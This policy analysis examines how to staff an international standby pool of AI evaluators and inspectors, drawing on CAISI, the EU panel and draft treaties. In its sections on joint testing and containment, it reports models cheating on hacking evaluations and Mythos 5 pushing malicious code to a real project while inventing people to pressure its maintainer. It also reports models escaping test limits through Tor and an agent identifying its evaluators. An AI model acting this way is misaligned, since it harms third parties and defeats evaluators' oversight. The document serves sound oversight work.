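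CAISI's operating budget is a better guide to its size than a headcount. The think tank IFP puts it at only $15 million. Jay Obernolte, a congressman who wants to give the centre a basis in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In March 2026 the centre invited AI experts to express interest in working there (Smith, 2026, *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*).

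CAISI has still tested several leading Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and GLM-5.2 after its release in June. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download.

CAISI's political position could cause more trouble for a roster than its size. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test findings. Some findings still came out the following month, in a joint assessment of the model Kimi K3 on AISI's website. NIST also says the centre's tasks include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so a foreign developer or its government could reasonably ask whose interests a CAISI evaluator would serve.

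### The international network

The institutes have a network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). AISI (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members changed the name around the time of a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, and the United Kingdom became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

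NAAIMES mainly shares methods. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, gives guidance on setting a test's objectives and choosing suitable evaluations. This is useful groundwork for a roster, because evaluators from different countries could at least start from the same instructions, but it is far less than GOARN's system of focal points and requests.

The one precedent for lending people is the agreement that the British and American institutes signed in April 2024, which provided for transfers of experts, joint tests and shared access to models. It would be worth knowing how many people have moved under it and for how long, since those figures would be the closest AI equivalent of GOARN's deployment records.

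China is not a member of NAAIMES, although Chinese companies make some of the models its members test. A roster drawn only from the ten members would include no Chinese experts. That might not matter for a British developer, but the Chinese government could easily use it as a reason to refuse a team.

### Evaluators outside government

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Apollo Research are independent organisations that test models for dangerous abilities and signs of deception. Irregular, a private firm, specialises in hacking tests. Developers and governments already ask such groups to check their work. AISI planned a review by METR after one of its own tests went wrong in July 2026, and Anthropic shared records with METR after its Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests.

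Much of the skill in evaluating AI is inside the AI companies, which can test a model throughout its development. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes separate assessments of biological and chemical abilities, hacking, and the ability to improve AI systems. Such a list indicates which skills a company has, but not how many of its staff have them. AISI's 100 or so people are therefore only a minimum for the worldwide total, and a full count would need headcounts from the companies.

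The independent groups would find it much harder to lend staff than a large public health institute would. If an organisation with a few dozen specialists lends five of them for six weeks, it may have to postpone a test that a developer or government was counting on.

### The EU's scientific panel

The nearest thing to an existing roster is the EU's scientific panel of independent experts. Article 68 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, provides for the panel, and Implementing Regulation 2025/454 sets out how it works. The Commission published that regulation in March 2025, called for applicants the same year and appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026, almost 15 months after publication (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

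Unlike GOARN, the panel consists of named individuals, whom the Commission has vetted in advance. They serve renewable two-year terms. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives a maximum of 60 members, with one to three experts from each EU member state and each of a few associated countries, such as Norway. With 27 member states and at least three associated countries, the national minimum fills at least half the places. This minimum should make the panel easier for small countries to trust, but the limit of three may have forced the Commission to pass over strong candidates from countries with many AI researchers.

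#### Conflicts of interest

Members of the European Commission's panel of AI experts may not work for or have a contract with a provider of AI models during their term, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The European Commission's (2025) call for applicants required each candidate to declare any interest that might reasonably seem to compromise their independence, including relevant circumstances of close family members. Selected members' declarations go on a public website. Candidates on the reserve list must also make declarations, so the Commission can replace a member without restarting the checks.

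These rules are stricter than anything in GOARN, and outsiders can check them, whereas the UN keeps the names on its chemical and biological weapons roster confidential. They also exclude everyone who currently works at a leading developer. A strict reading of the ban on contracts might also exclude some independent evaluators, because developers often hire them. The rules therefore make the panel more independent but leave it with less recent experience of the most advanced models.

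#### What the panel can do

The panel's strongest power of its own is the qualified alert. Under Article 90 of the Act, it can alert the Commission's AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the law's criteria for systemic risk. The panel must give its reasons. It cannot open an investigation itself, and the Commission decides what to do next.

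Article 92 comes closer to inspection. The AI Office may evaluate a model to judge whether the developer complies with the law, if the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert. The Commission can appoint independent experts, including panel members, to do the evaluation. It can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. An evaluator under Article 92 therefore has a legal claim to access, which AISI's staff lack.

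Article 69 also allows national governments to call on the pool's experts for their own enforcement work, though they may have to pay fees set by the implementing regulation. Fees would discourage frivolous requests, but they could also deter the governments with the fewest evaluators of their own. Under the Act, the fees should therefore take account of every member state's need for effective access.

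By December 2026 the panel had existed for only six months, too short to judge how well it works. The European Commission describes it as an advisory body. It has 60 registered members, but registration doesn't mean they are ready to leave their other work.

### What joint testing has shown

In the network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean evaluators tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. The organisers noted that minor differences in method could affect the results. In July 2025 the network moved on to agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. That exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Like the first, it was meant to improve the tests rather than rank the models.

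The British and American institutes have also jointly evaluated models before release, including Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. So evaluators from two countries can examine the same unreleased model, at least when the developer agrees.

Much of the disagreement between teams could come from how much computing they allow. Standard tests stop an agent once it has used a set amount. AISI found that raising this limit changed the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve, and how fast AI seemed to be advancing. Two careful teams could therefore give the same model the same tasks and disagree about whether it was dangerous because one had stopped it earlier.

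When models cheat, their scores are harder to interpret. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. An evaluator who checks only whether the model produced the right answer may credit it with a skill it did not use.

The choice of test can matter just as much. AISI and Irregular each compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The table combines AISI's results, as Constantin reports them, with those in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

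| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, Zero Energy network | Failed every attempt | Solved all 11 completed runs |
| Irregular, FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Irregular, FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Irregular, FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Irregular, FrontierCyber, elite | None solved | None solved |
| Irregular, CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

AISI's test alone suggests that the newer model went from complete failure to complete success, while Irregular's results show a large improvement that still leaves most of the hard challenges unsolved. The results are compatible because AISI's test involved breaking into one simulated company network, while FrontierCyber involves finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. But if an agreement limited models' hacking ability, a developer and an inspector could each cite a respectable test that supported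 their side.

The network's San Diego meeting produced a preliminary consensus on automated evaluation, according to NIST (2026). Agreement on how to run a test would remove one source of dispute, but governments would still have to choose which test to use and what score is too high.

### What one evaluation needed

AISI's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 shows how much preparation an evaluation can take. AISI tested the model on Zero Energy, a cyber range, or simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find.

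AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its cyber safeguards switched off. With the safeguards on, the model might have refused to attack the network, and the evaluators would have learned little about what it could do if someone got round the safeguards. An evaluator therefore needs the developer to provide a version of the model that ordinary customers cannot get.

| Stage | Time or cost |
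|---|---|
| Building the range | 5 months |
| Testing GPT-6.2 Astra | 4 days (10–13 November) |
| Median successful run | 15.4 hours and $168 |
| Fastest run | 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 |
| From the end of testing to publication | 18 days |

The model broke in on all 12 runs. At the median price, those runs would have cost about $2,000 in total. Some must have overlapped, because running them one after another would have taken more than four days. GPT-6 Astra was slower and more expensive, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

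Most of the effort therefore went into preparation. If a roster sent three excellent evaluators to a developer without a finished range, they could spend their whole mission building one. If the range, computing and access were ready, they could have a first result within a week, although AISI took more than two further weeks to publish its findings.

The result is limited because the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra starting access, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Even a well-staffed institute with five months to prepare can make a mistake that complicates its findings, and a team assembled in a hurry would probably make more.

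The range also went out of date almost at once, though De Zoete said AISI had expected it to last much longer. A radiation detector that a state registers in RANET may be useful for many years, but once every new model passes a test, the test can no longer show which model is the most dangerous. Someone would therefore have to pay for new tests even in years when nobody called on the roster.

### Keeping the model contained

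An evaluator can also cause harm. In July 2026 AISI was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, 122 times in all. It had given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identifies 19 actions in ten of the runs that were against real people and organisations or otherwise outside the limits of the test.

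Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being careful.

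AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its first alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. General security monitoring eventually detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Nobody was using a system designed to watch the models during the test.

The test also had ordinary design errors. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear unsolvable unless the model went beyond its limits. AISI had not told the models to avoid deceiving people, because earlier models had not seemed to need the instruction. Neither error fully explains what happened, since Mythos 5 sometimes misbehaved even with correct instructions.

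Three weeks earlier, AISI had published a case study on using AI models to look for misconfigurations in its research platform. Such a search is sensible, but it was unlikely to prevent this incident because staff had opened the internet connection deliberately. To prevent it, someone had to ask whether a decision that was reasonable for last year's models was still safe.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reviewed its test design, and could resume most of its work. One accident had interrupted a leading institute's most sensitive work for about two months. A roster that relied on AISI for this testing would have had to find someone else.

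Other evaluators have had similar accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems. An outside partner had built all the tests involved. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

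Containment also means keeping the model from learning about its evaluators. In a test AISI described in April 2026, an AI agent in an isolated environment worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research. An inspection team would want to protect the same kind of information, particularly if the developer could read the model's records afterwards.

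A biologist or hacking expert on a roster who writes excellent test questions may therefore still need to work with a security engineer. Checking a team's test environment before an emergency would also be sensible, much as WHO checks its medical teams before listing them.

### Evaluating a model and inspecting a building

None of the posts on AISI's blog between February 2024 and October 2026 is about inspecting a data centre. The institute may do work it does not publish, but its public record is almost entirely about models. An evaluator who can detect a model hiding its abilities may not know how to check that a rack contains the chips its owner declared.

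The table separates the two kinds of work. The last four rows are informed guesses, because no one has done these jobs under an AI agreement.

| Task | Useful background | Remote work | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model's abilities | Machine learning, plus a subject such as biology or hacking | Usually possible with the developer's cooperation | Already extensive |
| Checking how it got its results | Experience of how models cheat | Possible if the records can leave the site | Growing, with people checking |
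| Containing it during tests | Security engineering | Mostly possible | Live monitoring can block some actions |
| Counting and identifying chips | Computer hardware | Difficult without a first visit | Limited |
| Checking power use | Electrical engineering | Possible with meters the inspectors trust | Easy once the meters are in place |
| Tracing network connections | Network engineering | Partly, though hidden cables need a visit | Good for traffic, poor for cables |
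| Comparing records | Auditing and data centre operations | Often possible with copies | Good for finding inconsistencies |

Facility inspectors could come from quite different employers than evaluators do. A data centre technician, an auditor and an electrical engineer might make a better team for a chip count than three people from AISI. Many more people have those skills than work as AI evaluators, so supply may be less of a problem. But they would need training to recognise a hidden training run and to keep evidence that a hostile government could not easily dismiss.

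Remote evaluation is most convincing when the developer has little reason to cheat, because an evaluator who connects to a model over the internet generally has to trust that the developer has connected her to the right one. In an inspection, someone might have to visit the site to confirm this, even if colleagues then did all the testing remotely.

Automation is already reducing the number of people needed for some evaluations. AISI has released Transect, which helps evaluators follow what an agent did, and optstop, which ends a test once the results are precise enough. These tools could save a small team days of work, but someone still has to decide what to test and whether a strange result is a discovery or a mistake.

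Anthropic's search for incidents like its first three shows that automated review can cover a very large number of transcripts, the step-by-step records of what its models did, and still miss an incident. An AI agent first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from runs with internet access. Staff found that set, which contained the fourth incident, while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

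No human team could have read all of that. But the missing transcripts came to light because an outside organisation was going to look at the material. In the later search, Claude reviewed the behaviour of other Claude models. Inspectors who suspected a developer would probably want to use another company's model and choose for themselves which transcripts to read by hand.

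## Designing a standby pool of AI inspectors and evaluators

Proposals for checking compliance with an AI agreement usually describe what inspectors would examine in far more detail than who the inspectors would be. Even the most detailed proposal, a full draft treaty, does not specify how many inspectors it would need.

### Four designs

One option is a permanent international inspectorate like the IAEA's. According to Lawfare, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and others have pointed to the IAEA as a possible model. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) prefer a new "purpose-built inspectorate" modelled on the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. They studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Under two-party treaties the states inspected each other 95% of the time, while treaties with more parties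 used an institution's inspectors 47% of the time. They argue that two states can manage mutual inspections but hundreds can't easily coordinate them, and that governments find a neutral body's findings harder to dismiss as political. They leave the new inspectorate's staffing to later work.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) defines inspectors as "employees of the verification authority". Some would work full time inside the organisations most capable of banned research, as inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher deliberately leaves the design of the authority open, so the inspectors could be permanent or on temporary contracts.

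Governments could instead lend people from their national AI institutes. The closest proposal is probably *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which suggests that the institutes' network and the international AI summits could eventually lead to an agency with inspection powers. Such an agency could borrow the institutes' staff while it recruited its own. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) describes a more direct exchange, in which the United States and China would verify a slowdown by "simply placing human inspectors on the inside" of each other's AI companies. The inspectors would have read-only access to messages, code and computing records. The article does not specify how many inspectors would be needed or who would employ them.

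Private auditors are the third possibility. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for "genuinely independent third parties" to check AI companies' safety and security claims, so that the public does not have to rely entirely on governments for the expertise. An accreditation programme would certify the auditors, and an oversight body would check their work, as one does for the auditors of listed companies in the United States. At the highest of four levels of assurance, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. An inspector would need that kind of confidence, but Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

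The fourth design is a small core staff with a roster behind it. The closest proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition with a permanent technical body. Any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The treaty would ban the largest training runs, and medium-sized ones would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site before starting.

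For surprise visits to suspected sites, the technical body would help keep lists of inspectors "approved by both the Party being inspected and the Party that requested the inspection". These lists could easily serve as a roster, though Scher and colleagues do not call them that or say whether the people on them would have other jobs.

| Design | Closest proposal | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
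|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent inspectorate | Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Can leave at once | Slow to recruit and hard to size for a sudden rush |
| Staff lent by national institutes | *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | Uses evaluators who already work together | Institutes need the same people at home |
| Accredited private auditors | Brundage and colleagues | Draws on companies, non-profits and law firms | Auditors may depend on the companies they check |
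| Core staff with a roster | Scher and colleagues | Can grow quickly and then shrink | Needs advance approval of many people |

A core staff backed by a roster best fits the evidence from earlier rosters. The draft treaty would require a government to open a suspected site within 24 hours, and an office that first had to ask employers to release people would probably miss that deadline. A permanent team could go at once, as UNMOVIC's headquarters staff did in Iraq, and the roster could follow. But if only the United States and China signed, past treaties suggest that each would insist on sending its own people.

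### Institutions, people or tested capabilities

An AI roster should probably register named people, with their employers' written consent. If only an inspector's institute knows who she is, as in GOARN, two governments cannot approve her in advance.

Being on a roster is little evidence of skill, though, and training can lag far behind registration, as it has on the UN's roster for chemical and biological investigations. The accreditation programme that Brundage and colleagues propose would help by requiring everyone to have a basic knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Specialists could also earn endorsements in fields such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. People without accreditation could do limited technical work under supervision, which would also train them. Since AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, an endorsement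 should probably expire after a year.

The organiser could test and register chip-counting teams whole, as WHO does with its medical teams, and evaluators one by one.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academics, including graduate students, many of whom have the technical skills and could use the income. A university may be able to spare a doctoral student for six weeks more easily than a national institute could spare the head of its cyber team. The student would need an experienced leader, especially at a site whose owner did not want the inspection.

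### A duty to respond

A general duty to send people would probably shorten the list, so a limited guarantee seems better. If each institution kept two or three people on call for three months before others took over, the organiser would know how many people could leave in any given week. But those on call could only take on work they were able to drop, so their employers would want compensation.

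A treaty could oblige governments to support the standby pool. It would not automatically bind universities or companies, so each government would also need contracts or a domestic law.

### Who may trigger a deployment

If the host government must request inspectors, as it must request help under GOARN and RANET, a government with something to hide will not ask. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues only partly solves this, because a surprise inspection would need the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. Because declared facilities would be monitored continuously, the veto would matter most for hidden ones, where surprise inspections are most useful.

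Removing states' power to veto inspections may not be enough to ensure that inspections happen. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state has no right to refuse a short-notice challenge inspection, but Scher notes that no state has ever requested one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states hesitate to accuse a country with a powerful protector, and propose automatic triggers, so that an unexplained pattern in computing data would start an inspection without any state having to make an accusation.

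Automatic triggers would produce false alarms. An aluminium smelter uses about as much electricity as a large data centre, and Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to visit smelters and desalination plants to check that they haven't been converted into data centres. Calling up a roster for each visit would be wasteful. Two permanent inspectors could go first, and the head of the technical body could send for more people if they found chips.

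The draft treaty limits surprise inspections to 20 a year in any one country. If each inspection used five people, those in the United States and China alone could require 200 deployments a year, compared with GOARN's average of 147 worldwide.

### Who pays

Under the draft treaty, the members of the Executive Council would fund the regular budget, so at first the United States and China would pay for all of it. This would be simple to arrange, but either country could weaken the inspectorate by paying late.

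Salaries are a harder problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on the most advanced AI models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A permanent inspectorate that matched industry salaries would be very expensive, but a roster would have to match them only for short periods. Six weeks of one engineer's time would cost about $58,000 at the bottom of the industry range and $346,000 at the top.

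GOARN saves money by leaving experts' salaries to their employers. That would be a mistake for inspections, because a developer would have good reason to distrust an inspector paid by a competitor. The roster should pay its inspectors itself, as UNMOVIC did, and compensate public institutes for the staff they lose.

If a company chooses and pays its private auditor, the auditor may fear losing future work after an unfavourable report, even when the fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues want progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that don't make auditors depend on the companies they audit. Developers could, for example, pay into a common fund, and the roster's office could choose the inspectors.

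### Conflicts of interest

Many of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that make them, used to work there or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding all the shareholders could leave too few qualified auditors. They recommend a compromise:

- The lead auditor should own no direct stake in the company under audit, and everyone else on the team should disclose any stake.
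- People who move between auditors and AI companies, in either direction, should wait for a cooling-off period. If a long wait would exclude too many, someone who has recently left a company could do a narrow technical task but not lead the audit.
- Audit firms should avoid depending on one client for much of their income. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, which may be too strict for a field with so few large clients.

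A specialist with a conflict of interest could still do the real work while an independent leader merely signed the report, a risk Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. Personal signatures have improved results in financial auditing, and they might at least make the leader check the specialist's work before signing.

Many AI companies are privately owned, so a former employee may be unable to sell her shares at short notice. If the organiser announced conflict-of-interest rules during an emergency, the rules could exclude people who would have sold their shares with more notice. It would be better to collect disclosures at registration and record which companies each person may inspect. The rules should also treat an index fund that includes an AI company differently from a large personal shareholding, or they would exclude people for having an ordinary pension.

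Inspections also need a rule that keeps current employees of developers covered by the agreement away from their rivals' sites. Even if an engineer owns no shares in the rival she visits, her employer would benefit if that company had to stop work, and she might learn its secrets. These employees could still analyse selected material elsewhere, in a group drawn from several countries and companies, as outside missile experts did for UNMOVIC.

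Inspectors may also favour their own countries. Requiring both an American and a Chinese inspector to approve a training run is a sensible check, because neither government has to trust the other's employee. But either inspector could withhold approval to slow a rival. A government could also keep the best inspectors off the approved lists. Limiting how many it can reject would help, as would settling the lists before anyone knows which site is under suspicion.

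A halt would free some experts for the roster. Scher and colleagues expect that some researchers could lose their jobs, and mention a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Someone who used to run large training jobs would know where to look for a hidden one. But she might also own shares in her old employer and hope the halt ended soon, so she would suit a specialist role better than a leading one.

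### Remote or on-site work

Early in an agreement, inspectors and evaluators would probably have to do most of their work on site. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspection can often substitute for verification technology that does not exist yet. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get round monitoring devices in or attached to chips until researchers improve them.

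*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now but notes that it takes many people and cannot provide continuous monitoring. As remote monitoring improves, inspectors could visit less often. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that they might then check only a random sample of chips or racks at the largest sites, to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring.

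Colleagues at home could help from the start if they had a secure connection. Under the draft treaty, inspectors could not remove data or storage devices from a training facility, but they could review code and data remotely through a system approved by the technical body. If that system were not ready beforehand, the evaluators would have to travel.

The draft treaty also has a rule that would help a roster short of specialists. If the technical body cannot verify what a set of chips is doing, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors or other approved means must confirm that they stay off. An electrician can check that a hall of servers has no power, so the site could wait safely for an evaluator. The operator would lose money every day and would want the evaluator to come soon, but its customers, possibly including hospitals, would also lose their service.

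### Clearance and access in advance

Negotiators who cannot agree on access may leave the most important activity out of the agreement. The 1963 test ban treaty did not cover underground nuclear tests, which, as War on the Rocks points out, were the kind that required intrusive verification. The IAEA did not have its model inspection agreement until about thirteen years after its founding.

Under the draft treaty, officials could watch a site during the 24 hours before a surprise inspection and search people and vehicles leaving it. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared facility within 12 hours of leaving an international airport. These deadlines are useful only if the inspectors already have visas, security clearance, insurance and a signed confidentiality agreement.

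Some obstacles are legal. Brundage and colleagues note that export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information, so an American company could break the law by showing it to a Chinese inspector. Governments would have to create an exception before the first visit. Inspectors also need some protection against lawsuits over honest findings, because a developer could otherwise threaten a small institute with legal costs it could not afford.

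The developer will worry about its own secrets, so it could give visitors monitored computers or have them work in a controlled room on its premises. Each developer could agree on these arrangements with the roster's office in advance and test them in a practice visit, which would also show whether the inspectors could do their work under those conditions.

### How large the pool would have to be

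Suppose, for illustration, that a new agreement requires a team of five at each of 12 sites for 12 weeks. If each person stays for six weeks and nobody goes twice, the mission needs 120 people.

Suppose also that 40% of the pool is ready to deploy, that half of those people are needed at home because of the same crisis, and that conflicts of interest exclude 30% of the rest. Only 14% of the pool can then be sent (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7), so sending 120 people requires a pool of about 857. If no one were needed at home, about 429 would be enough.

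The 40% was measured in the 2022 survey of GOARN partners, but the number of sites, team size, length of stay and other two percentages are assumptions. The 40% is a share of institutions, not people, so an institute with twenty epidemiologists counted as ready if it could spare one. The survey took place during the pandemic, so some of the partners that were not ready may already have been keeping staff at home, and the calculation may count part of that loss twice.

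The table varies the percentages and keeps the 120 deployments.

| Case | Ready | Kept at home | Excluded for conflicts | Pool needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40% | 50% | 30% | 857 |
| No loss to work at home | 40% | 0% | 30% | 429 |
| High end of the GOARN survey range | 67% | 50% | 30% | 512 |
| Low end of the GOARN survey range | 22% | 50% | 30% | 1,558 |
| Stricter conflict rules | 40% | 50% | 60% | 1,500 |
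| Ready institutions can spare a quarter of their listed people | 10% | 50% | 30% | 3,429 |
| Members guarantee people, and 90% keep the promise | 90% | 0% | 30% | 190 |

Guaranteed availability makes the biggest difference. An organiser with a limited budget would probably do better to pay 190 people to be on call than to put 857 names on a roster, though nobody has tested whether 90% of people on call would keep their promise in a real crisis.

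Team size matters about as much. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, the work of slightly more than four people at 40 hours each, so a team of five could cover one post and little else. American nuclear plants have two resident inspectors each, while thirty American inspectors watched a single Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk under a 1987 treaty. With the starting percentages, two people per site would require a pool of 343, and thirty would require 5,143.

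The known supply of evaluators is about 160 people, less than a fifth of the 857. It consists of the technical staff of the UK's AI Security Institute and the members of the EU's scientific panel. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues roughly estimated that the leading AI companies had about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 names on the publications of six developers and rounded up for companies that publish no such list.

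A pool of 857 would be about 17% of those 5,000 people. But if the conflict rules excluded 90% of company staff, a pool drawn only from the companies would need 6,000 people, more than the estimated total. The assumption that the rules exclude only 30% therefore makes sense only if most members come from universities, public institutes and other industries.

The shortage is less severe if inspectors don't all have to be AI specialists. If each team of five includes two evaluators, the pool needs 343 evaluators instead of 857, and technicians, auditors and electrical engineers could fill the other 514 places.

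A halt might also mean that fewer people are kept at home by their jobs. Scher guesses informally that work on advancing AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, which would free many company researchers. But national institutes would probably be busier than ever. So the assumption that half the ready people stay at home may be too high for former company staff and too low for government evaluators.

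The mission would be fairly cheap. Its 720 weeks of work would cost about $7 million to $42 million at the industry salaries above, before travel. But training all 857 members for two weeks a year would take 1,714 weeks of their time, more than twice as much as the mission. Most of the cost of a large pool would therefore come from keeping people prepared, which is another reason to prefer a smaller pool with firm commitments.

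### A halt would outlast an emergency roster

The main objection to a standby pool is that a halt would last too long for short deployments. The draft treaty has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. Inspectors were at Votkinsk for thirteen years. Keeping thirty people at a time at that one site in six-week turns would have taken about 3,400 deployments, more than any roster of busy experts could supply. Frequent rotation would also make it harder for inspectors to notice small differences in how a site worked.

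A roster could still be useful in the first weeks, while the inspectorate hired permanent staff. Scher and colleagues want monitoring of the largest groups of chips, equivalent to more than 10,000 H100s, to begin on the first day. Groups above 1,000 would follow by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. A new organisation could not recruit and train staff by the first day, but it could call on people whom both governments had already approved.

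But twelve weeks may be too short. That period would end before day 100, when inspectors would still be registering smaller groups of chips and accompanying them to monitored sites. Recruitment could also take much longer. If it took almost 15 months, as it did for the EU's panel, 12 sites would need about 660 deployments in the meantime. With the starting percentages, that would require a pool of about 4,700 people if nobody went twice.

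So the plan works only if recruitment begins before the agreement takes effect. Governments could choose the inspectorate's first managers and agree on its contracts during the negotiations, which often last for years. Roster members could have the right to apply for permanent posts, and both sides would learn during the members' first six weeks whether the job suited them. Where there were still too few staff, operators could keep their chips switched off.

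After that, the roster could be much smaller. It would supply specialists for unfamiliar models and extra people for surprise inspections, and it could keep former inspectors available. The OPCW limits its inspectors to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. An AI inspectorate could avoid such a limit, or at least invite people who leave to join the roster, provided they did not go to work for a developer.
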